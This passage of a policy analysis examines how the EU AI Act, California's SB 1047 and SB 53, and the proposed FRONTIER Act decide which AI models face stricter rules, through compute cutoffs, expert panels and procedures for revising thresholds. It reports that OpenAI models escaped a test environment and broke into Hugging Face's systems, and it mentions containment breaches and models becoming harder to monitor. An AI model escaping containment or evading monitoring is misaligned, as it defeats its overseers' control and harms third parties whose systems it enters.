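Their reason for counting users is that a model with a political or cultural bias could have a large effect across millions of users, even if it shifts each user's views only slightly and is far from the most capable model. This differs from the usual reasons for regulating powerful models. They consider such harms less severe than a catastrophe but almost certainly already happening.

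Reach alone might not be enough to justify a designation. Recital 111, in the European Commission's online edition, treats "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the Act's definition of systemic risk, which Röttger and colleagues quote, is limited to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. A recital can help interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The provider of a widely used model that lacks high-impact capabilities would therefore have a reasonable argument against designation.

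### A list without weights

Annex XIII does not assign weights to its seven criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", so the Commission has to consider all of them but may give most of the weight to one. Two officials who agree on every fact about a model could therefore reach different decisions.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study in the collection, shows how much the method of combining evidence can matter. It addresses the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. It reduces 14 cognitive abilities to four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Its method rates the demands of individual test questions, compares the model with humans, and combines the results for the four domains into one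 measure of generality.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.3 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 0.75, its geometric mean 0.68 and its harmonic mean 0.60, because a low score lowers the last two more. With a cutoff of 0.7, the model would count as general-purpose only under the ordinary average. Burden and colleagues compare these averages but don't recommend a single method or cutoff, because they think both depend on context and need regular revision.

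The Annex XIII criteria are even harder to combine because they have no common unit. Nobody has proposed how to weigh GPQA scores against numbers of business users, for example. Because the criteria have no set weights, the Commission can respond to kinds of models that the drafters did not foresee, but a provider below the compute cutoff can only guess whether its model will be designated.

### From notification to the courts

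The procedure in Article 52, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, begins with the provider, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the high-impact condition or of learning that it will. Since a provider can calculate the compute in advance, the two weeks may start before training does. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

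The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The Commission's guidelines require the argument to be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog. A provider might show that it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train an unsuccessful design that performed far below the leading models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for replying.

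If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model once it learns that the model exists. It may also designate a model on the basis of Annex XIII. Article 52 contains no separate rebuttal stage for a provider facing an Annex XIII designation. General EU law partly makes up for this, since a company has a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure against it, and the institution must give reasons.

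The Commission must then publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no date for the first list. Customers and competitors would see from the published list which models carry the strict duties and, over time, how the Commission interprets its criteria.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. For example, the provider might show that the leading models had become far more capable than its own or that the model had lost most of its users. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

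Article 52 contains no similar procedure for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption. Read literally, the text keeps such a model in the class however outdated it becomes, unless the Commission has accepted a rebuttal or raises the cutoff.

A provider can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation. It normally has about two months to do so, and it can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The duties continue to apply in the meantime unless the court suspends them. No AI provider is known to have brought such a case, but companies have used the same route to challenge their designation as gatekeepers.

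### A model just below the cutoff

A hypothetical language model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It has 12,000 registered business users in the EU and scores 78% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on the hardest level of MATH and 90% on HumanEval. It falls within the rules for general-purpose models because it generates text and its training used 80 times the compute at which the Commission normally treats such a model as general-purpose.

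The presumption does not apply, because the model's reported compute of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is 80% of the 10^25 threshold. But the Commission allows a 30% error, so the true total could be slightly above the threshold. Another 2 × 10^24 FLOP used for reinforcement learning or generating private synthetic data would also bring the model to the threshold.

The provider next has to ask whether the model has high-impact capabilities anyway. The formula from Hobbhahn and colleagues gives:

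(2.60 × 0.78) + (3.27 × 0.60) + (2.30 × 0.70) + (1.98 × 0.90) − 5.25 ≈ 2.13

This is more than twice GPT-4o's 0.99, so the model would qualify if GPT-4o were the reference, but not if the reference were OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79. The proposal noted in July 2025 that o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The leading models have advanced a long way since then, so results that were impressive in early 2025 no longer show that a model matches the frontier. The provider should notify the Commission if "strong" means strong by the standards of late 2026, but probably has no duty to do so if it means strong for the model's size.

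The Commission could still designate the model. The model has 12,000 business users, above the 10,000 threshold, so the Commission must presume that it has a high impact on the internal market. That presumption settles only one of the seven criteria and does not make designation automatic. If the benchmarks put the model near the frontier, the Commission would have a solid case, because the model's capability, reach and near-cutoff compute would all support designation. If they put it a generation behind, the case would rest mainly on the number of business users, and the provider could object that systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities.

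The Commission "may" designate a model, so it could also lawfully decide not to. A provider might lower its legal risk by documenting how its model compares with the leading ones, but it cannot be certain from the text of the Act whether the model will be designated.

### Changing the numbers

The Commission can change both the cutoff and the criteria by delegated act, a legal instrument that lets it amend specified parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Article 52 also lets it specify and update the Annex XIII criteria, so it could probably add a figure for end-users or guidance on weights. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each block a delegated act by objecting within three months, and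 either can extend that period by another three months.

Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the compute threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

So far, most of the pressure has been for a higher cutoff. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for one to ease the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the figure and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked the Commission to raise the cutoff to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025, arguing that the existing cutoff would cover less capable models than the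 law was meant to. It also asked for capability tests as an optional alternative to compute.

The experts who studied compute for the Joint Research Centre also arrived at a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP. They wanted it to identify roughly the ten to twenty most advanced models, so that the AI Office could examine each one properly. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP on various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They suggested reviewing the cutoff twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute.

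The objection to a higher cutoff is that it would miss dangerous models. A provider whose model is above the cutoff has to notify the Commission and, if it wants an exemption, justify it. If a model is below the cutoff, the Commission has to find it and show that it is equivalent to the most advanced models. Raising the cutoff to 10^26 would shift that work to the Commission for every model between the current cutoff and the new one, and some of these might be highly capable. The industry submission itself concedes that a compute threshold risks "overlooking substantial performance gains" achieved with relatively little compute.

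A higher compute cutoff therefore makes sense only if the Commission actively uses its power to designate exceptions below it. The industry's optional capability test would not solve the problem, because a provider whose model falls below the cutoff would have no reason to choose it.

### The record since August 2026

By early December 2026, four months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, neither official sources nor the press had reported that it had used this power to designate any model below 10^25 FLOP. The list that Article 52 requires does not appear to be public. The Commission may have taken steps it has not announced, but it would have to put any model it designated on the list.

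The cutoff also appears to be unchanged. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and simplified some paperwork (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, and there are no reports of a later delegated act.

The Commission has been more active with providers it already knows. According to its published answers on the Act, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them during the year before enforcement began. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU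 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. A public list would partly supply this information.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified lab incidents as the first test of the new powers. These incidents concern the conduct of leading developers, whose largest models almost certainly exceed the compute threshold, so the Commission has not needed to designate any models in order to act. A less prominent model below the threshold is harder to deal with because its provider has little incentive to disclose that it might match frontier models. The AI Office must then find the model itself or wait for the scientific panel to raise an alert.

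## The EU scientific panel and its power to raise alerts

The European Commission ultimately decides which models to designate, but the AI Act gives outside experts a formal way to start the process. A scientific panel of 60 independent members can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a particular general-purpose model. An alert can lead to an investigation and then to designation. The panel is the main working example of an expert body with a defined role in deciding which AI models face stricter rules.

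Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel and Article 90 for its alerts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the detailed rules.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission invited applications to the panel between June and September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Candidates needed a PhD or equivalent experience. The regulation allows up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew.

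The Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for people from elsewhere. According to the Commission's list, it filled 11 of these places, including two people each from the United States, Britain and Canada. Most members work at universities, and the others work for independent research groups, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

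Some members helped develop methods for classifying models. Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the proposal to combine benchmark results into a single capability score, and Lorenzo Pacchiardi co-wrote the framework for measuring generality. Yoshua Bengio, another member, had already supported revising the 10^25 FLOP cutoff. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

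The panel also advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, and helps national authorities that ask for support. It usually works in teams of three, with two contributors and a rapporteur who leads the task.

### How an alert works

Under Article 90, as given on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk class. The model can be well below the compute cutoff, but it must be general-purpose.

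Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without a request from the AI Office, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office has requested, so they would do this work unpaid.

They can gather evidence from public sources and from their own research. If at least three members ask, the chair may also arrange a hearing with outside parties. To get confidential documents from a provider, they have to go through the AI Office:

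1. The rapporteur obtains the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members.
2. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the documents and why the request asks for no more than necessary.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, and must give reasons if it refuses.
4. If it agrees, the Commission can require the provider to supply the documents.

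Only an appointed rapporteur can request documents. Under one article of the regulation, the Commission appoints rapporteurs, but another article refers to appointment by the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run together. Either way, members who start an alert on their own initiative seem to need official cooperation before they can ask for documents.

Access to the documents is also restricted to the rapporteur and contributors, who can read them for a limited time through a secure system. The other 57 panel members would therefore have to vote based on what these three colleagues could tell them without breaching confidentiality.

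The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a point of contact at the provider. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. Neither Article 90 nor the regulation requires the panel to hear from the provider before raising an alert.

The panel needs a simple majority of its members to issue an alert, which means 31 votes when every seat is filled. Because the majority is of all members, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. Alerts would be much easier to pass if the panel could use this method.

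After receiving a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied it. The AI Office can then use the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes from the provider, but it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. The two-week limit applies only to the AI Office's first response, and the regulation sets no deadline for deciding whether to designate the model.

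The AI Office may also decline to act on an alert. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and the European Commission's regulation requires the AI Office to close an alert if it decides against any measures. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* page, makes a response sound automatic by describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

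The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert or to tell the AI Board that it has done so, although the Office must give reasons for refusing a request for documents. The list of panel documents that the secretariat must publish includes opinions and recommendations but does not specifically mention alerts. The AI Office could therefore reject a warning that 31 experts had supported without the public finding out. Requiring it to publish brief reasons, with trade secrets removed, would make this harder and create little extra work.

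### The panel's first six months

The Commission had hoped to use alerts much earlier. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on them for a year from August 2025, after the duties for general-purpose models began and before it had its full investigative powers. But the panel had no members for ten of those twelve months.

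When the Commission gained its full powers in August 2026, it used them without an alert from the panel. It demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The requests followed several security incidents at AI companies. In one July incident, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

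On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

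The panel met in person for the first time at its second regular meeting, on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office also invited them to suggest further topics.

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the press had reported any qualified alert. The panel may have sent one confidentially, but the Commission's account of the November meeting describes only advice and planning.

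The absence of alerts is weak evidence against the panel. The Commission already knew about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so an alert would have added little. A capable model below the compute cutoff, from a less prominent provider, would be a better test.

### The case for expert judgment

Deciding whether a model matches the most advanced ones takes far more judgment than checking a compute total. Someone has to choose the tests, notice when a model has performed below its real ability, and decide how to weigh the Annex XIII criteria.

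The AI Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The panel adds 60 specialists, whose expertise includes cyberattacks, risk assessment and measuring compute. They have other jobs, so they are not equivalent to 60 full-time staff, but they follow research that a small unit could easily miss.

Experts can also question what providers report. In November 2026, three civil-society groups, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' declarations. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Panel members could help verify these claims, and they can raise an alert about a provider that has declared nothing.

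Another argument for experts is that they are further from politics. A commissioner may hesitate to designate a European start-up's model, given French and German pressure over the cutoff, or may not want to provoke the American government. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and Article 68 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

Panel members are less independent of the Commission, which selects them, appoints the chair, decides on renewals and assigns the paid work. The panel also needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. These powers don't let the Commission dictate a vote, but a member who wants a second term might be reluctant to embarrass it.

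### What experts cannot supply

The panel's members are experts without a democratic mandate. They can estimate how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept or how much cost a small developer should bear. The Act deals with this by leaving the binding decision to the Commission. This makes the panel weak, since it can neither designate a model nor force the Commission to investigate one.

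The panel also lacks assured access to unreleased models. It can obtain confidential documents only through the Commission, so any limit on the Commission's powers also limits the panel. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, it was unclear whether the Commission could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases. The Commission can appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but this doesn't extend its legal authority. A company that used a dangerous model only internally might therefore escape the panel's notice.

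The process is also slow. If members need confidential documents, the AI Office can take two weeks to consider the request, and the provider then needs time to reply. The members must then write the alert and get 31 votes, after which the AI Office can take another two weeks to respond. All this could easily take more than a month before any formal evaluation begins, whereas a model with published weights can spread around the world within days. An alert based on public evidence would be faster because it could skip the request for documents.

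Relying on a panel also makes the law somewhat less predictable. A developer can calculate its model's training compute but can't predict how 60 people will vote, especially when experts disagree about which risks are serious. An alert creates no duties by itself, which limits the harm to developers, but it can lead to an investigation. There is no equivalent procedure for removing a harmless model from the strict class, and the panel can only advise the AI Office on such a model's classification.

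### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about advanced AI have often worked with the companies that build it. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (September 2024), published before the Commission had written the panel's rules, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned that AI companies had spent heavily to influence universities and think tanks. The Act requires the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts of interest, but ICCL argued that it could not do so and should exclude anyone who had one. ICCL suggested that these experts could instead join the Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes industry representatives.

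Under the final rules, a member may not be an employee of an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) set the same condition for applicants. Members must also declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The secretariat publishes these declarations, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules.

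These rules exclude a company's current staff and consultants but may allow other ties. They do not expressly bar former employees. A company's grant to a professor's university may not count as a contract with the professor, in which case the professor would probably have to declare it but could still serve. The regulation also forbids contracts that "could affect" a member's independence. Some such qualification is necessary, since anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with an AI provider, but it leaves officials to decide which contracts matter.

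ICCL's objection therefore still applies to industry-funded research. But if the Commission excluded everyone whose department had received industry money, it might lose many of the people best able to judge an advanced model, and the nationality rules already restrict its choice. Publishing the declarations is a reasonable compromise, provided that the Commission keeps members off cases in which they have an interest. The regulation requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, but does not expressly require a conflicted member to abstain from voting on an alert.

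An AI provider could try to overturn a designation that began with an alert by arguing that the experts involved were not objectively impartial. ICCL pointed to a March 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in which a pharmaceutical company successfully challenged a decision on that ground. The provider could look for evidence in the panel members' published declarations.

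## Letting experts or officials revise the cutoff: California and the FRONTIER Act

A legislature can set a compute threshold and let someone else change the number. The EU, for example, lets the Commission amend the 10^25 cutoff by delegated act. American lawmakers have proposed three other arrangements. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have reset the cutoff every year with the approval of an expert board. Under SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, officials only advise the legislature. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let a federal official raise the cutoff but not lower it.

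### SB 1047 and the Board of Frontier Models

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

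The compute figures were temporary. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating both of them. New figures would have taken effect only with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models:

- five members appointed by the governor and confirmed by the state Senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
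- two academics with expertise in AI, appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly;
- two members appointed by the Senate Rules Committee, for whom the bill set no field of expertise.

The agency would have written any new figure, and the board could have blocked it. The agency had to consider how much compute had been used for models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers.

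Board members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member would probably have had to come from a company with no covered models. But whoever appointed a member could remove them at will, so a governor who disliked a vote could have removed up to five of the nine members.

Neither the agency nor the board could change the cost floors of $100 million and $10 million, which would have risen only with inflation. This made the power to lower the cutoff almost useless. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million. If the agency had lowered the cutoff to 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with that much compute would still have been far below the $100 million floor.

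An earlier version of the bill would have covered efficient models that used little compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the text the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced this capability test with the $100 million floor, which excluded models that used a lot of cheap compute.

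Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) contrasted thresholds based on cost and computation with an evaluation of a system's "actual risks". He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

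Newsom called adaptability critical but did not mention the yearly updates in his message. The updates would not have met his main objection, because the agency and the board could change only the amount of compute and could not choose a different measure.

His alternative is hard to put into practice because many of the bill's duties applied before training began, when nobody can yet test the model. *Legal Considerations* adds that risk is even harder to measure than capability. A law based on actual risk would have to either wait until the model existed or rely on a forecast.

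### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

Newsom asked a group of scholars to recommend a better approach, and Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025. They sort thresholds into four kinds by what the law measures. The table gives their examples, and its last column applies their observation that some figures become available much later than others.

| What the law measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the developer knows the figure |
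|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer staff are partly exempt from keeping US workplace-injury logs | Before training |
| The cost of development | Training compute | Plants need a US air-pollution permit above 100 or 250 tons of emissions a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After training |
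| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act applies extra rules to platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can exempt small companies, and if they want to prevent cyberattacks, they can test for hacking ability. The choice may then change depending on how early the figure is known, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. To illustrate the verification problem, they cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which created a risk that hardly any would decide it did. SB 1047 had a milder form of this weakness because developers would have assessed their own training costs.

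Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues see compute as at most an initial filter. They find tests of risk and measures of impact promising for safety law, but say that nobody has settled which tests to trust and that the users of open models are hard to count. They want a way to replace whatever measure legislators choose as well as to update the number, whereas SB 1047 provided only for updating the number.

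### SB 53 and yearly advice

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Three definitions determine whom it covers. A "frontier model" is a "foundation model" (one with broad training data and general uses) above the 10^26 FLOP cutoff. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and a "large frontier developer" is one that also exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold.

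Newsom had therefore accepted a law based on the kind of threshold he had criticised. The change is easier to understand because SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Wrongly including a harmless model therefore does less damage under SB 53, though wrongly excluding a dangerous one is just as serious.

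California's Department of Technology must now tell the legislature every year whether and how to update the three frontier definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of official reports. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It must also consider the act's criteria for a predictable definition, which closely match the three practical considerations in the California Report.

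CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that an earlier draft would have let California's attorney general periodically update the definition of a foundation model. Legislators removed this power before passing the bill.

Because the department only gives advice, it can recommend changes that SB 1047's board could not have made, such as replacing compute with a capability test or covering distilled models. But its recommendations take effect only if the legislature passes another bill and the governor signs it. If the department recommended a lower cutoff on 1 January 2027 and legislators agreed that year, the new cutoff would normally apply from January 2028.

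### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create similar rules nationwide. The text dated 22 July 2026 is an early version that leaves the bill number and committee blank. The bill would apply only if Congress passed it and the president signed it.

The bill copies California's cutoff of 10^26 FLOP and its way of counting compute. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

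| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
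| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety measures and report at least every six months |

A company has to meet both financial conditions to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion on AI but earned only $20 million would stay in the bottom tier, even if it was training one of the most capable models for its own use. The spending condition also excludes some companies that can afford a frontier model. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs $70 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 14 runs.

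The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It would probably displace much of SB 53, leaving California little to revise in its yearly review.

#### A cutoff that can only go up

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute cutoff and the financial thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising or keeping them. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation.

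This restriction conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best suited to include models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute cutoff. But if the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous, the Under Secretary could only leave the cutoff unchanged and publish the finding.

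The restriction makes the law more predictable. A company training a model well below 10^26 FLOP would know that no official could bring it under the Act halfway through the project. The restriction also prevents an agency from gradually extending the law to ordinary software. But the bill could have achieved much of this by letting the Under Secretary lower the cutoff within a fixed range and after the same 180 days' notice.

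#### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a particular frontier model. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by roughly the same scale of harm as California's law. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer must normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
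2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

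The Secretary must publish final orders, with sensitive details removed, and send every order to Congress within three days. A company that violates an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully does so could face up to ten years in prison.

Developers can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. They have much less protection against a provisional order. The Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would conduct the hearing, and until a final order replaced the provisional one, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never consider whether it had been justified. Some delay in review is understandable in an emergency, but the bill could allow review afterwards.

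Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these procedures. They could not use another law on that ground, as they might be tempted to do after the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. They might still try to get around this limit by giving a different reason for restricting a model.

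The suspension power generally applies only to models above the compute cutoff, so raising the cutoff would also remove models from its reach. One useful exception is that an order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, regardless of how much compute they used. This would stop a developer from distilling the suspended model into a smaller one and releasing that instead. The order would not bind an unrelated company that had already collected the outputs and was acting alone.

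### How many models a fixed cutoff will cover

The best argument for a power to raise the cutoff is that the number of models above it may grow faster than regulators can handle. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this growth from 296 models released between 2017 and 2023. Their method has four main steps:

1. They project the total computation used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold estimate from an earlier forecast and the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data.
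2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They assume that the largest model takes between about 5% and 50% of each year's training computation, and divide the total among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Models in one size class together receive roughly ten times as much computation as those in the class ten times smaller.
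4. They fill each size class with randomly chosen models until its share runs out, then count the models above each cutoff. They repeat the simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

The table gives their median results. The first two columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
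|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning also caution that these are not counts of regulated models, because some models will never be available in the EU or the United States and some may not count as general-purpose. But their database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low.

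They tested the method by reconstructing the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true figure fell within their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence that the forecast intervals are reliable, but the method used data from those same years, which makes the evidence weaker. A count of models released since the forecast would be a better test.

Despite these uncertainties, the forecast gives a rough estimate of how many models a higher cutoff would exclude. Its median is 27 models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the Under Secretary raised the FRONTIER Act's cutoff tenfold, to 10^27, the law would no longer cover about 54 of the 81 models above 10^26. That would greatly reduce the regulator's workload, but the forecast provides no evidence that those 54 models would be safe.

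Kumar and Manning also consider a cutoff tied to the largest existing model. For example, a regulator could announce every three months that the rules would apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. In their median forecast, this covers about 15 new models a year, a steady number that would let the regulator plan its staffing. The cutoff would change without anyone having to choose a new number, but someone would have to establish how much compute the largest model had used, which its developer might keep secret.

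The drawback is that one company's training run would change the rules for everyone else. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff would be 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then trained one with 5 × 10^27, the cutoff would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be exempt from rules that would have applied to it earlier. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A moving cutoff suits a regulator that wants to study the newest and least understood models, but it is a poor way to control a specific danger, such as help with a biological weapon, because that danger doesn't shrink when a larger model appears.

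### Advice or delegated power

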